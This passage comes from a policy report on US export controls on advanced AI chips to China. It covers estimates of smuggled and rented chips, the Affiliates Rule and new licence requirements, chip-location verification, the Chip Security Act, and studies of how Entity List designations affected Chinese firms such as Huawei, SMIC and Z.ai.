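Legal sales of the better chips have been small by comparison. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the US government decided in December 2025 to allow them. Converting SemiAnalysis's figure gives a central estimate 30 times as large.

| Source | What it covers | Published figure | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
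| Epoch AI | Smuggled chips, to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 466,000 (range 211,000 to 1.1 million) |
| Patel and colleagues | Restricted Nvidia chips in China, to November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | 840,000 to 1.5 million |
| Juniewicz | Gap between Chinese and Malaysian records, 2024–25 | $3.2 billion | Up to 90,000 |
| Nanos and colleagues | Suspicious server trade, 2026 | At least $11 billion | About 220,000 |
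| Grunewald | Licensed H200s, since December 2025 | 40,000 chips | 40,000 |

Earlier legal sales involved many more chips, but much slower ones. Epoch AI calculates that China bought almost $18 billion of H20s before the April 2025 licence requirement, with computing power equal to about 220,000 H100s. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's TPP, implying that China bought nearly 1.5 million chips. By this measure, smugglers delivered three times as much computing power with a third as many chips. TPP slightly understates how well the H20 runs models, because the chip has fast memory.

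Rented chips are the hardest to count, because they can be legal and never cross China's border. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together "probably make up almost half" of China's AI computing power. He had earlier estimated that smuggled chips alone made up between a tenth and a half of China's training capacity in 2024, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*.

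As a rough check, Epoch AI's numbers imply that China had about 1.2 million H100 equivalents from legal purchases and domestic production at the end of 2025. For smuggled and rented chips to nearly match that, Chinese companies would have to rent about 500,000 H100 equivalents on top of the 660,000 smuggled. This seems plausible, since the audit of Megaspeed alone located about 86,000 chips. But Grunewald was writing almost a year later, and both the rented and domestic totals had probably grown by then.

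### What China would have bought

Judging the effect of the controls requires comparing the chips China has with the chips it would have bought without them. Even if many restricted chips reach Chinese users, that alone does not show that the controls have failed.

Nvidia's finance chief said in 2023 that China had historically provided 20% to 25% of the company's data-centre revenue, and The Economist puts the share at about 22% before the October 2022 controls. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power, which implies a world total of about 22 million H100 equivalents. If China had kept a 22% share, it would have had about 4.8 million. It had about 1.9 million at home, or 2.4 million with the rough figure for rented chips. Smuggling increased China's domestic stock by more than half but left it far below 4.8 million. Even at the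 top of Epoch AI's range, with 1.6 million smuggled, the total including rented chips would be about 3.3 million.

This calculation depends heavily on the 22% figure, which is a share of one company's sales and may not have lasted. American companies have since outspent Chinese ones on data centres by a wide margin, so China's share might have shrunk even without controls. If it would have fallen to about 11% anyway, smuggling and renting have made up for everything the controls blocked.

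China's own policy also accounts for some of the shortfall, although American controls are one of the reasons for that policy. The Chinese government restricted H20 imports after the United States allowed them again in July 2025. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the H200 sales do not appear to be altering China's push to build its AI industry on domestic technology.

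Controls can also raise prices for buyers who evade them. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a company with a fixed budget would get only half to two-thirds as many.

How much the shortfall should reassure Washington depends on what it wants the controls to prevent. If the aim is to limit how widely China can use AI across its economy and armed forces, China's total computing power matters, and the controls have probably reduced it. The total matters less if the aim is to stop any Chinese developer from training a leading model, because a single company might still gather enough chips in one place. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled computing power roughly equals what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025.

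## What has been done to stop evasion, and does it work?

Since September 2025, the US government has introduced measures against most of the routes that barred buyers use to get AI chips. There is little direct evidence yet on whether they work. The rule against buying through subsidiaries applied for only six weeks before the government suspended it, and the latest measures took effect on 19 November 2026. It is easier to work out what each measure could stop and what it would miss.

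| Measure | Route it targets | What it leaves open | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | Subsidiaries of listed companies | Stakes below 50%, sister companies, hidden owners | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Licences for five countries | Resellers and server buyers in Southeast Asia and Brazil | Other countries, purchases inside the United States, convincing lies | In force |
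| Tighter presumption for chip factories | Designers who order chips for somebody else | Front companies with headquarters in other countries | In force |
| Section 744.24 | Large rentals abroad | Rentals below the limit or inside the United States | In force |
| Location verification | Moving chips out of the approved country | Rented chips, and chips that vanish before installation | Voluntary |

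### The Affiliates Rule

A listing did not originally cover a company's subsidiaries, so suppliers could keep selling to parts of Inspur for two years. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued at the end of September 2025, automatically extends a listing to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties. These parties include those on the Entity List, the Military End-User List and parts of the Treasury's sanctions list, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Expands Entity List Controls to All Unlisted Foreign Affiliates*.

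The rule also made listings apply to a company's offices worldwide. Cleary Gottlieb's *US Significantly Expands Export Control Restricted Party Lists to Reach Affiliates* gives the example of a listed Chinese company with a sales office in Malaysia. Previously, the licence requirement covered the company's addresses in China but not the Malaysian office, even though it was part of the same company.

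Exporters must add together the stakes of all listed owners. Suppose that a listed Chinese chip designer owns 30% of a data-centre company in Singapore, and a listed Chinese research institute owns 25%:

30% + 25% = 55%

The rule applies to the Singaporean company even though neither owner has a majority. Holland & Knight's *BIS Expands Impact of US Export Controls With 50 Percent Rule* explains that the company then receives the strictest treatment that applies to any of its listed owners. If only the institute's entry has a presumption of denial, the company gets one too, although the institute owns a quarter of it.

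Ownership can also run through a chain of companies. Suppose Northlake AI, the invented listed company from the earlier example, owns 60% of a holding company in Hong Kong, which owns 60% of a firm in Malaysia. Northlake AI's economic interest in the Malaysian firm is only 36% (60% × 60%), but exporters test each link separately. The rule covers the holding company because Northlake AI owns most of it, and it covers the Malaysian firm because the holding company owns most of that firm. The National Law Review compares the rule to the Treasury's 50% rule for sanctions, which works the same way.

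If Northlake AI reduces its stake in the holding company to 49%, and the holding company owns all of the Malaysian firm, the rule covers neither company. The Malaysian firm can then buy more freely, even though Northlake AI's interest in it has risen from 36% to 49%.

A listed company can therefore escape by selling a few shares to a friendly investor. It could also keep the shares but register them to a nominee, who holds them on its behalf. This should make no legal difference, because the listed company is still the real owner, but a seller who checks the company register will see only the nominee's name.

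BIS tried to limit this by giving exporters two duties. An exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of a customer must find out how much. If it can't, it must get a licence or drop the sale, unless a licence exception applies. A significant minority stake does not trigger the licence requirement, but Kharon quotes BIS as saying that such ties present "a Red Flag of potential diversion risk", so the exporter must investigate further. Both duties depend on the exporter first finding the listed owner.

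Checking only Chinese customers would not be enough. Kharon found that most of the majority-owned subsidiaries were in China and Russia, but hundreds were in trade and finance centres such as the EU, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom. One European example was Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker whose Chinese parent, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024.

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, the United States agreed to suspend the rule for a year from 10 November as part of a trade truce. In return, China agreed to suspend the broad export controls it had announced on 9 October on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the US suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027, without giving a reason. The rule will take effect again then unless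 BIS extends the suspension again or changes the rule.

Its return would make little difference to sales of the most advanced chips, which already need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is Chinese. It would mainly affect slower chips, parts for chipmaking tools and other goods that a listed company's subsidiaries can still buy without a licence.

### Licences for five countries

Under the November 2026 rule, a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these countries present a higher than normal risk of diversion. The Southeast Asian countries are an obvious choice because they often appear in the smuggling cases, but Brazil is more surprising, since none of the large prosecutions so far has involved a route through it. The Commerce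 Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

A licence requirement gives BIS the buyer's name, the quantity and the intended site before the chips leave. Without one, officials may learn of a suspicious order only when the supplier reports it or the chips turn up in China. The requirement also makes the initial sale illegal if nobody applies for a licence. Previously, a shipment to an unlisted, non-Chinese buyer in Thailand could be lawful until someone sent the chips on.

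But a licensing officer has to rely on the same account from the buyer as the salesperson did. An application from the Southeast Asian buyer in the Super Micro case might well have looked reasonable, and an officer in Washington would have known no more about the warehouse than Super Micro's auditors did. A licence is most useful if someone later checks that the chips are where the application said they would be.

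Buyers headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, do not need a licence in the five countries if the exporter meets reporting requirements. This lets American cloud companies keep building data centres in Malaysia without waiting for a licence from BIS. It also gives smugglers a reason to present an American company as the end user. A front company registered in Delaware should not qualify if its real headquarters are elsewhere, but someone has to discover where they are.

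Smugglers can also route chips through other countries. C4ADS found suspicious shipments through India, which is not one of the five. Smugglers can buy chips inside the United States too, where they need no export licence until the chips leave. The defendants in the Florida and Texas cases allegedly obtained chips from American suppliers. Nanos and colleagues believe re-exports from the United States are the largest source of smuggled chips, but they share their detailed data only with paying customers, so outsiders cannot check this. If they are right, licences for Southeast Asia will miss much of the trade whenever smugglers can hide the export or send it through another country.

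BIS is also putting pressure on governments. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. American officials need the local authorities' help to inspect a data centre in Johor, and a government that depends on American chips for its AI industry has a strong reason to provide it.

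### Chip factories and the designers who use them

In the Sophgo case, TSMC could measure the chip its customer ordered but did not know who would use it. To address this problem, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) now requires factories to presume that any logic chip made with a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or better is a restricted AI chip, even if the customer says it is for something else.

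*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (이형두, 2026) describes three ways to overcome the presumption. The first was to have a designer that BIS had approved or that met its criteria for authorisation. The second was for the factory to verify the chip itself, and the third was for an approved packaging company to confirm that the finished chip had fewer than a set number of transistors, normally 30 billion. Smaller designers without approval relied on the last two.

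A transistor count is easy to check but is only a rough guide to computing power. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors. At the same ratio of performance to transistors, a chip with 30 billion would have a TPP of:

15,832 × 30 ÷ 80 ≈ 5,900

Such a chip would exceed the 4,800 threshold and still need a licence, but a factory that relied on the count might not realise it. A designer could also split a large processor into several smaller chips and have someone else join them.

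The November rule removes the last two options for designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in the five diversion-risk countries or in groups of countries of concern, including China and Russia. They now need to qualify as an approved or authorised designer, or their factory needs a licence. 이형두 says the rule targets Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia that order AI chips from Korean and Taiwanese factories.

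This makes another case like Sophgo's harder, because BIS would have a chance to examine the designer before a factory delivered its chips. A front company headquartered in Taiwan or Ireland, for example, could still use the other options if it hid its Chinese parent. The change also affects honest designers. A Singapore start-up that makes a camera chip on an advanced process can no longer rely on an approved packager's count. Korean companies expect to lose some business as a result, since six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean.

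### Who checks where the chips are?

Most of these measures assume that someone can discover a lie about a chip's owner, location or use. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls depend on such checks after a sale but do not provide the means to carry them out.

Exporters make the first checks by screening customers against the lists and collecting information about the customers' owners, but they seldom know where every chip ends up. Nvidia, for example, sells partly through large distributors, which supply many smaller resellers around the world. If a reseller later diverts the chips, Nvidia or a server maker is normally liable only if it had "knowledge" of the diversion.

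BIS can also carry out end-use checks, in which an official visits a buyer before BIS grants a licence or after the goods arrive. These visits need preparation, travel and usually the host government's cooperation. The inspector also needs to know which goods should be there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that BIS's export records show what a buyer has received but not what it has now, and that BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require buyers to keep an inventory.

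Avellar and Grunewald assessed ten ways of checking chips that could be ready in about a year. They looked for methods that private companies could mostly carry out, because they doubted that BIS would have enough staff. Their ratings for eight of them show the trade-offs:

| Method | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing shipping documents | Low | Forged papers |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Low | Front companies in a plausible line of business |
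| Deeper checks on a customer's owners | Medium | Missing or outdated ownership data |
| Fixed cameras in the data centre | Medium | Staged or AI-generated video |
| Auditing how much computing a provider rents out | Medium | Customers who use several providers |
| On-site inspections | High | Cost, and staged equipment |
| Asking the owner to send back randomly chosen chips | High | Swapped serial numbers |
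| Measuring how quickly a chip replies to a signal | High | No information before installation |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, since nobody has tested the methods against real smugglers. "High" means that even a well-resourced group linked to a government would find the method hard to evade. That rating seems generous for on-site inspections as companies now conduct them. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly fooled inspectors with dummy servers, and one posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone they meet, turn on machines and look for signs that someone has moved the labels.

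Requiring owners to send in chips would avoid some of these problems. BIS would keep a registry of chip serial numbers and owners, choose chips at random, and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to an American embassy or another approved office. A chip already in Shenzhen would probably arrive late or not at all. The short deadline matters because an owner with several weeks could borrow the chip back.

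A small sample can reveal a large diversion. Suppose that a data centre has secretly sent a fifth of its chips to China, roughly the share by value that prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. If BIS asks for 20 chips, the chance that all 20 are still there is:

0.8^20 ≈ 0.012

BIS would therefore have about a 99% chance of asking for at least one missing chip. If only 1% of the chips were missing, the chance would fall to about 18%, and BIS would need to request around 300 chips for a 95% chance. The method is better at catching a company that diverts whole shipments than one that sells off a few servers.

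The disruption might be small. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which the operator had to replace about 0.45% a year anyway. Setting up the system would take more work. BIS has no registry of chip owners, and keeping one would depend on resellers and foreign governments reporting each change of owner. Embassies would also need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake.

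None of this would reveal what a customer does with rented chips. Auditors could examine a cloud provider's billing and allocation records to find out. Avellar and Grunewald proposed such audits before the November rule, to add up the total work a customer's chips had done. Section 744.24 limits computing speed instead, so an auditor would need to know how many chips the customer could use at once. Providers would have to share information, as banks do to detect fraud, to find a customer that had split its order among them.

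Software can also help distinguish AI training from other work. Ansari cites classifiers that identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using data such as power consumption and network traffic. The tests took place in cooperative data centres, and researchers have not systematically tested the method on customers who disguise their work.

### Locating a chip by its reply time

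The signal-delay method uses the fact that nothing can send a reply faster than light. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random message. The chip signs it with a secret key that is unique to that chip and sends it back. The time this takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after a round trip of 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds.

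A quick reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply proves little, because the network may be congested or the owner may have added a delay to hide the chip's location. The system therefore works best if owners have to prove that their chips are in the approved place and explain why any chips stop replying quickly.

Avellar and Grunewald also mention that smugglers could use faster connections to make a chip seem closer than it is. This would be difficult over a long distance, because even a signal that travelled to Shenzhen and back in a straight line at the speed of light would take about 17 milliseconds. It could work near China's borders, where a chip has to move only a short distance to be in the wrong country. A smuggler could defeat the measurement over any distance by taking control of a landmark, or by extracting the chip's secret key and putting it in a machine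 near one.

The cost is modest. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. At about $400,000 for a server with eight chips, the highest annual estimate would buy about 31 servers. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which it reportedly plans to introduce on its Blackwell chips. Nvidia's version is optional, so smugglers presumably won't use it.

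Even a compulsory system would have gaps. It could not locate a chip in a crate or warehouse, so smugglers could still divert chips in transit. If BIS knew when each chip should first come online, a chip's failure to do so would be a warning sign. Rented chips in Malaysia would pass every test, regardless of who was using them, because they really are in Malaysia.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of verification mandatory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent to or within foreign countries. The requirement would apply when chips are exported or transferred, so it would do little about those already in China.

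The bill lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism. The options include on-site audits, company statements and location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These differ greatly in strength. Company statements are weak evidence because a smuggler who will forge a serial number will also sign a false statement.

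Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, since advance notice gives a smuggler time to set out dummy servers. Commerce could fix this in the detailed rules.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him otherwise. He describes its representatives' reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", although they put nothing in writing. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's own work on location software makes Foster's account believable.

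On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bill and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). By 8 December the House's text included all three, and Congress was on course to pass them within days, according to *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which cited Bloomberg. If the bill passes, Commerce could still take until late 2027 to impose the requirement.

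### BIS's resources and its penalties

BIS is a small agency for this amount of work. In fiscal year 2024, it had a budget of about $191 million and roughly 600 employees to handle licensing and enforcement for every kind of item it controls. It had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027, more than twice the 2024 budget. Avellar and Grunewald think that even this would not be enough, partly because BIS's technology is outdated.

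The November rule adds to BIS's workload by requiring it to review licences for five more countries, assess chip designers and decide which data centres may serve Chinese customers. More staff would help, but new officers need training, and foreign governments must agree to host them.

Private auditors could do some of the checking. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit them, as no such system exists yet. The auditors would need protection from the influence of the companies they inspect, because an auditor has a reason to be lenient if the audited company chooses and pays it.

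BIS has imposed large penalties on companies with substantial business at stake. In April 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for supplying Huawei without a licence, which BIS called the largest standalone administrative penalty in its history. The penalty was roughly 27% of the sales' value of about $1.1 billion. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking tools, agreed to pay about $252 million over equipment that reached the listed Chinese chipmaker SMIC through South Korea. That was twice the value of the exports, the most the law allowed.

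Such penalties give large manufacturers a good reason to check their customers. They do less to deter a small dealer. Suppose that a dealer buys a chip for $100 and sells it in China for $200, the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled prices. The maximum fine would be twice the sale price, or $400. If the authorities caught and fully fined a quarter of such dealers, the average fine per sale would be:

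0.25 × $400 = $100

That would cancel the dealer's profit before other costs. If they caught only a tenth, the average fine would be $40 and the dealer would still make a substantial profit. In practice, BIS may collect nothing from a front company abroad that has no assets and can close at any time.

Prison is a stronger deterrent for people American authorities can arrest, and a wilful violation carries a sentence of up to 20 years. But the case against Ruei-Tsang Chang and the other Super Micro defendants is unusual because prosecutors had video, messages and a large American company's records. Cases like this take years, though a dealer can move a shipment in days.

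### The first weeks of the November rule

Suppliers reacted quickly to the new licence requirements. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order. Some data-centre companies with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have paused loans to related projects.

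These reports suggest that the rule has changed behaviour well beyond known smugglers. A supplier that cannot tell an honest Malaysian customer from a dishonest one may stop serving both until BIS issues licences. The halt probably also interrupts some diversion, but it may last only until companies learn how to apply for licences. The chips that data centres are selling could also give smugglers new opportunities, because second-hand sales involve less contact with the manufacturer.

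Chip prices in China may be an early sign of whether smuggling has become harder. Smuggled chips already sell at a premium, and a fall in supply should increase it. Licensed H200 sales, better Chinese chips and any new restrictions from Beijing would also affect the price, so a rise would be easier to attribute to harder smuggling if customs records also showed fewer expensive servers reaching China through Southeast Asia.

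## What has being listed done to AI firms?

Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, two years after BIS put the company on the Entity List, and took until about 2025 to recover. Other listed companies have done better. The chipmaker SMIC has more than doubled its sales since 2020, and the AI developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has kept releasing strong open-weight models. They might still have grown faster if they hadn't been listed. The effect of listing is also hard to separate from that of the wider ban on advanced chips, which applies to unlisted Chinese companies too.

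| Company | Listed | Main loss | Main replacement | Main cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | May 2019 | Google's phone services, then chips from foreign factories | Its own operating system and Chinese-made chips | Listing, once it covered foreign-made chips |
| SMIC | December 2020 | Tools for its most advanced chips | Heavier use of older foreign tools | Wider controls on chipmaking tools |
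| Inspur | March 2023, six subsidiaries in March 2025 | Unlicensed purchases of American processors | Purchases by unlisted subsidiaries until 2025 | Listing, once it covered the subsidiaries |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | January 2025 | Slower Nvidia chips that other Chinese firms could still buy | Chinese chips | Listing, though the wider ban had already restricted Nvidia's best chips |

### Huawei

Huawei's listing first cut off its access to Google's services, and the company responded by developing its own operating system (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024, *Technological Decoupling*). Few buyers outside China wanted a phone without Google's apps, but Huawei's total revenue still rose by 19% in 2019 and by 4% in 2020.

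Huawei's sales collapsed after BIS extended the foreign direct product rule in 2020 and TSMC stopped making its chips. Part of the fall in 2021 came from Huawei's sale of its Honor phone brand in November 2020, which it made so that Honor could buy chips again. The wider ban on advanced chips began only in October 2022, so Huawei is the clearest case of damage from being listed. Losing access to foreign factories evidently hurt it far more than losing American goods.

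Huawei's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 467.8 billion yuan ($69.6 billion), according to Xinhua's *Huawei's H1 revenue up 9.55 pct amid rising R&D spending* (2026). That is slightly more than its 454 billion yuan in the same period of 2020. Its profits have not recovered as well. Yicai Global's *Huawei’s First-Half Profit Falls 36% Amid Record R&D Spending* gives a net profit of 23.8 billion yuan, or 5% of revenue, compared with 9% in early 2020. Component costs rose, and research took 26% of revenue, up from about 14% in 2018. Some of that research is presumably meant to replace parts and software that Huawei used to buy.

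Huawei has done particularly well in AI chips. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports estimates by the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in that period, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). If IDC's percentages refer to units, Huawei shipped about 560,000:

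678,000 ÷ 0.34 × 0.28 ≈ 558,000

Listing made it harder for Huawei to manufacture AI chips, but the wider ban gave it customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the company's share of the Chinese market before the controls at about 95% (*Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). Beijing's promotion of Chinese chips also helped Huawei. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer that BIS listed in December 2022, has benefited in the same way. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the two companies are set to dominate China's market for AI server chips.

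### SMIC

BIS listed SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, on milder terms. It applied a presumption of denial only to items "uniquely required" for making chips at 10 nanometres or below, and reviewed other licence applications case by case. SMIC could not buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, the most advanced tools for printing circuit patterns, because the Dutch government had not let their only maker, ASML, ship them to China.

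SMIC used older machines to expose the same layer of a chip several times, which is slower and wastes more chips but can produce finer patterns. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made. SMIC's revenue grew from $3.9 billion in 2020 to $8.0 billion in 2024, mostly from less advanced chips.

*The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that China's several hundred older lithography machines can print "millions of high-end logic dies" for Huawei's AI processors in 2026. Its publisher, the American Enterprise Institute, is a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls on chipmaking tools. The newsletter AI Central reports that SMIC plans to double its 7-nanometre capacity this year. SMIC has therefore become Huawei's main replacement for TSMC, but it still depends on imported machines.

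Listing probably did less to slow SMIC than the October 2022 controls on chipmaking tools and the Dutch and Japanese controls that followed in 2023. Those rules covered every advanced Chinese chip factory, whether or not it was on the list.

### Inspur and Z.ai

BIS listed Inspur in 2023 but did not list the publicly traded subsidiary that runs its main server business until March 2025. The subsidiary's revenue fell 5% in 2023, then rose 74% in 2024 to about 115 billion yuan as Chinese internet companies bought AI servers. The wider chip ban limited which Nvidia chips Inspur could put in those servers, but its competitors in China faced the same limit.

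The 2025 listing covered the companies that bought the processors. The subsidiary's revenue still grew by about 45% in the first nine months of 2025, although third-quarter revenue was roughly level with a year earlier. The lack of growth that quarter could be an early effect of the listing, but it could also reflect the new licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 or Beijing's pressure on companies not to buy the chip.

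Being listed changed less for Z.ai. BIS listed it in January 2025 for AI research that BIS said advanced China's military modernisation, but the company had already needed a licence for Nvidia's best chips for more than two years. The listing extended that requirement to the H20, three months before it applied to all buyers in China.

When it was listed, Z.ai said the listing would have no substantial effect on its business. Its revenue in the first half of 2025 was about 191 million yuan, more than four times as much as a year earlier, though its losses were far larger than its revenue. In January 2026 it raised over $500 million by selling shares in Hong Kong. That month it also released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei chips. In February it released the weights of GLM-5, a large language model that it said could run on several Chinese makers' chips. Training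 an image model takes much less computing power than training a leading language model, so the image model is only limited evidence that Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's.

Listing began to matter more to Z.ai when the United States relaxed the wider ban. Under the January 2026 policy, other Chinese companies could apply for H200s with some chance of approval, but listed ones could not. The disadvantage has been small so far because Beijing has restricted H200 purchases. It would grow if both governments let the trade expand.

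### The licences that followed listing

Many suppliers got permission to keep selling to Huawei and SMIC. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the US government approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for sales to Huawei and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for sales to SMIC, according to congressional documents reported by Deccan Herald. Officials approved 69% of applications to supply Huawei and more than 90% of those to supply SMIC, according to MalaysiaNow (2021).

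These sums overstate the trade, because a licence allows a sale but does not require one. Commerce said at the time that companies used only about half of their licences. SMIC's total revenue in 2021 was $5.4 billion, so it could not have bought $42 billion of goods in a year or two. Suppliers may have requested generous limits to avoid applying again.

The approval rates still suggest that, in those six months, listing let the government choose which goods Huawei and SMIC could buy rather than banning all sales to them. For example, the government let Huawei buy American chips for laptops and 4G phones, but not the most advanced phone chips. It could also tighten the restrictions without changing the list. In May 2024, after Huawei announced a laptop with a new Intel processor, it revoked Intel's and Qualcomm's licences to supply Huawei. By 2025 BIS was granting almost no licences for any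 listed company, so listing had become close to a ban on buying goods subject to the EAR.

A study that treats every listing as the same event averages the effects of very different restrictions. A company listed in 2020 might have kept most of its American suppliers for several years, while one listed in 2025 would have lost them immediately.

### Comparing listed firms with similar firms

Economists have tried to isolate the effect of listing by comparing listed companies with similar unlisted ones. Suppose a listed company's revenue falls from 100 to 80 while a similar unlisted company's rises from 100 to 110. The estimated effect is a loss of 30, because the listed company would presumably have grown by 10 too. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two companies' revenues would have changed by the same amount without the listing.

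That assumption is hard to meet because BIS picks firms in strategic fields, which may already be growing quickly or attracting state support. Researchers can match firms on size, industry and past performance, but not on the intelligence that led BIS to list one rather than the other.

The largest estimated losses are in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* by Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), who work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They compared 149 listed Chinese firms with about 2,100 similar unlisted ones, using accounts from 2012 to 2024. On average, listing reduced revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%. It had no clear effect on profit or on solvency ratios, which indicate whether a firm can pay its debts. The two groups had followed similar trends before the listings, which makes the comparison more believable.

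The sample is narrow, however. BIS had listed 1,227 Chinese entities, and most had too little financial data to include. The remaining firms had about 640 employees on average, so the results may not apply well to a company as large as Huawei. Albertson and colleagues also required at least three years of accounts after listing. That excludes Inspur, Z.ai and any company that closed soon after BIS listed it, so the study is poorly suited to testing whether listing drives firms out of business.

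A bigger problem is that the accounts do not show whether a listed firm moved its business to an unlisted affiliate. If it did, its own revenue would fall even if the corporate group lost nothing. Some of the 58% could be evasion that the study counts as damage.

#### Research spending

Several studies find that companies placed on entity lists put more effort into research. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* compared publicly traded manufacturers and found that listing raised research spending relative to firm size by 16.58% the following year. It attributed the rise to government subsidies, changes in inventories and a greater willingness to take risks.

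Research intensity, the ratio of research spending to assets, can rise simply because assets fall. If a company keeps spending 5 million yuan on research while its assets fall from 100 million to 94 million, its intensity rises from 5% to 5.3%. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, argue that this explains much of the apparent increase. They studied manufacturers and technology companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2015 to 2022, and matched each newly listed firm with an unlisted one that had seemed about as likely to be listed. Research spending did not change significantly, but assets fell by about 6%.

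A 6% fall in assets would raise research intensity by only about 6%. To produce the whole 16.58%, the measure of size would have had to shrink by 14%:

1 − 1 ÷ 1.1658 ≈ 0.14

The explanation is therefore plausible but incomplete. When Hayakawa and Yang used another statistical method, the fall in assets also disappeared, but they still found no clear change in research spending. Few listed firms in their sample had more than a year or two of data after listing, so the study could have missed a slow increase in research spending. They also counted unlisted companies in a listed firm's group as listed, which could have diluted the effect if those companies kept buying freely.

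The clearest finding is that government subsidies to listed firms rose by about 23%. The increase was concentrated among companies whose license applications faced a presumption of denial, while those subject to case-by-case review built up inventories. Chinese taxpayers therefore bear part of the cost of listing, and that part does not appear as a loss in the companies' accounts.

The studies also disagree about productivity. The MITRE averages imply that revenue per employee fell by over a third, since revenue dropped much more than employment. Hayakawa and Yang found that productivity gradually rose. The publicly traded firms they studied may have had better access to state support and to other suppliers than the firms in the MITRE sample, but neither study tests this.

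#### Patents

Cao and colleagues, writing for the World Bank, found that listing reduced firms' patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% after adjusting for how often later patents cited them. They identified 182 listed firms in a global patent database and compared them with unlisted firms, giving more weight to those with similar patenting histories. The main estimates cover companies that BIS listed between 2013 and 2019.

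The decline came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. These firms did less joint work with Americans after listing, which suggests that losing contact with researchers mattered as well as losing goods. But the US Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that began in 2018, also discouraged scientists from working together. Cao and colleagues control for sector-wide changes, but this would not remove the effect of scientists avoiding particular companies.

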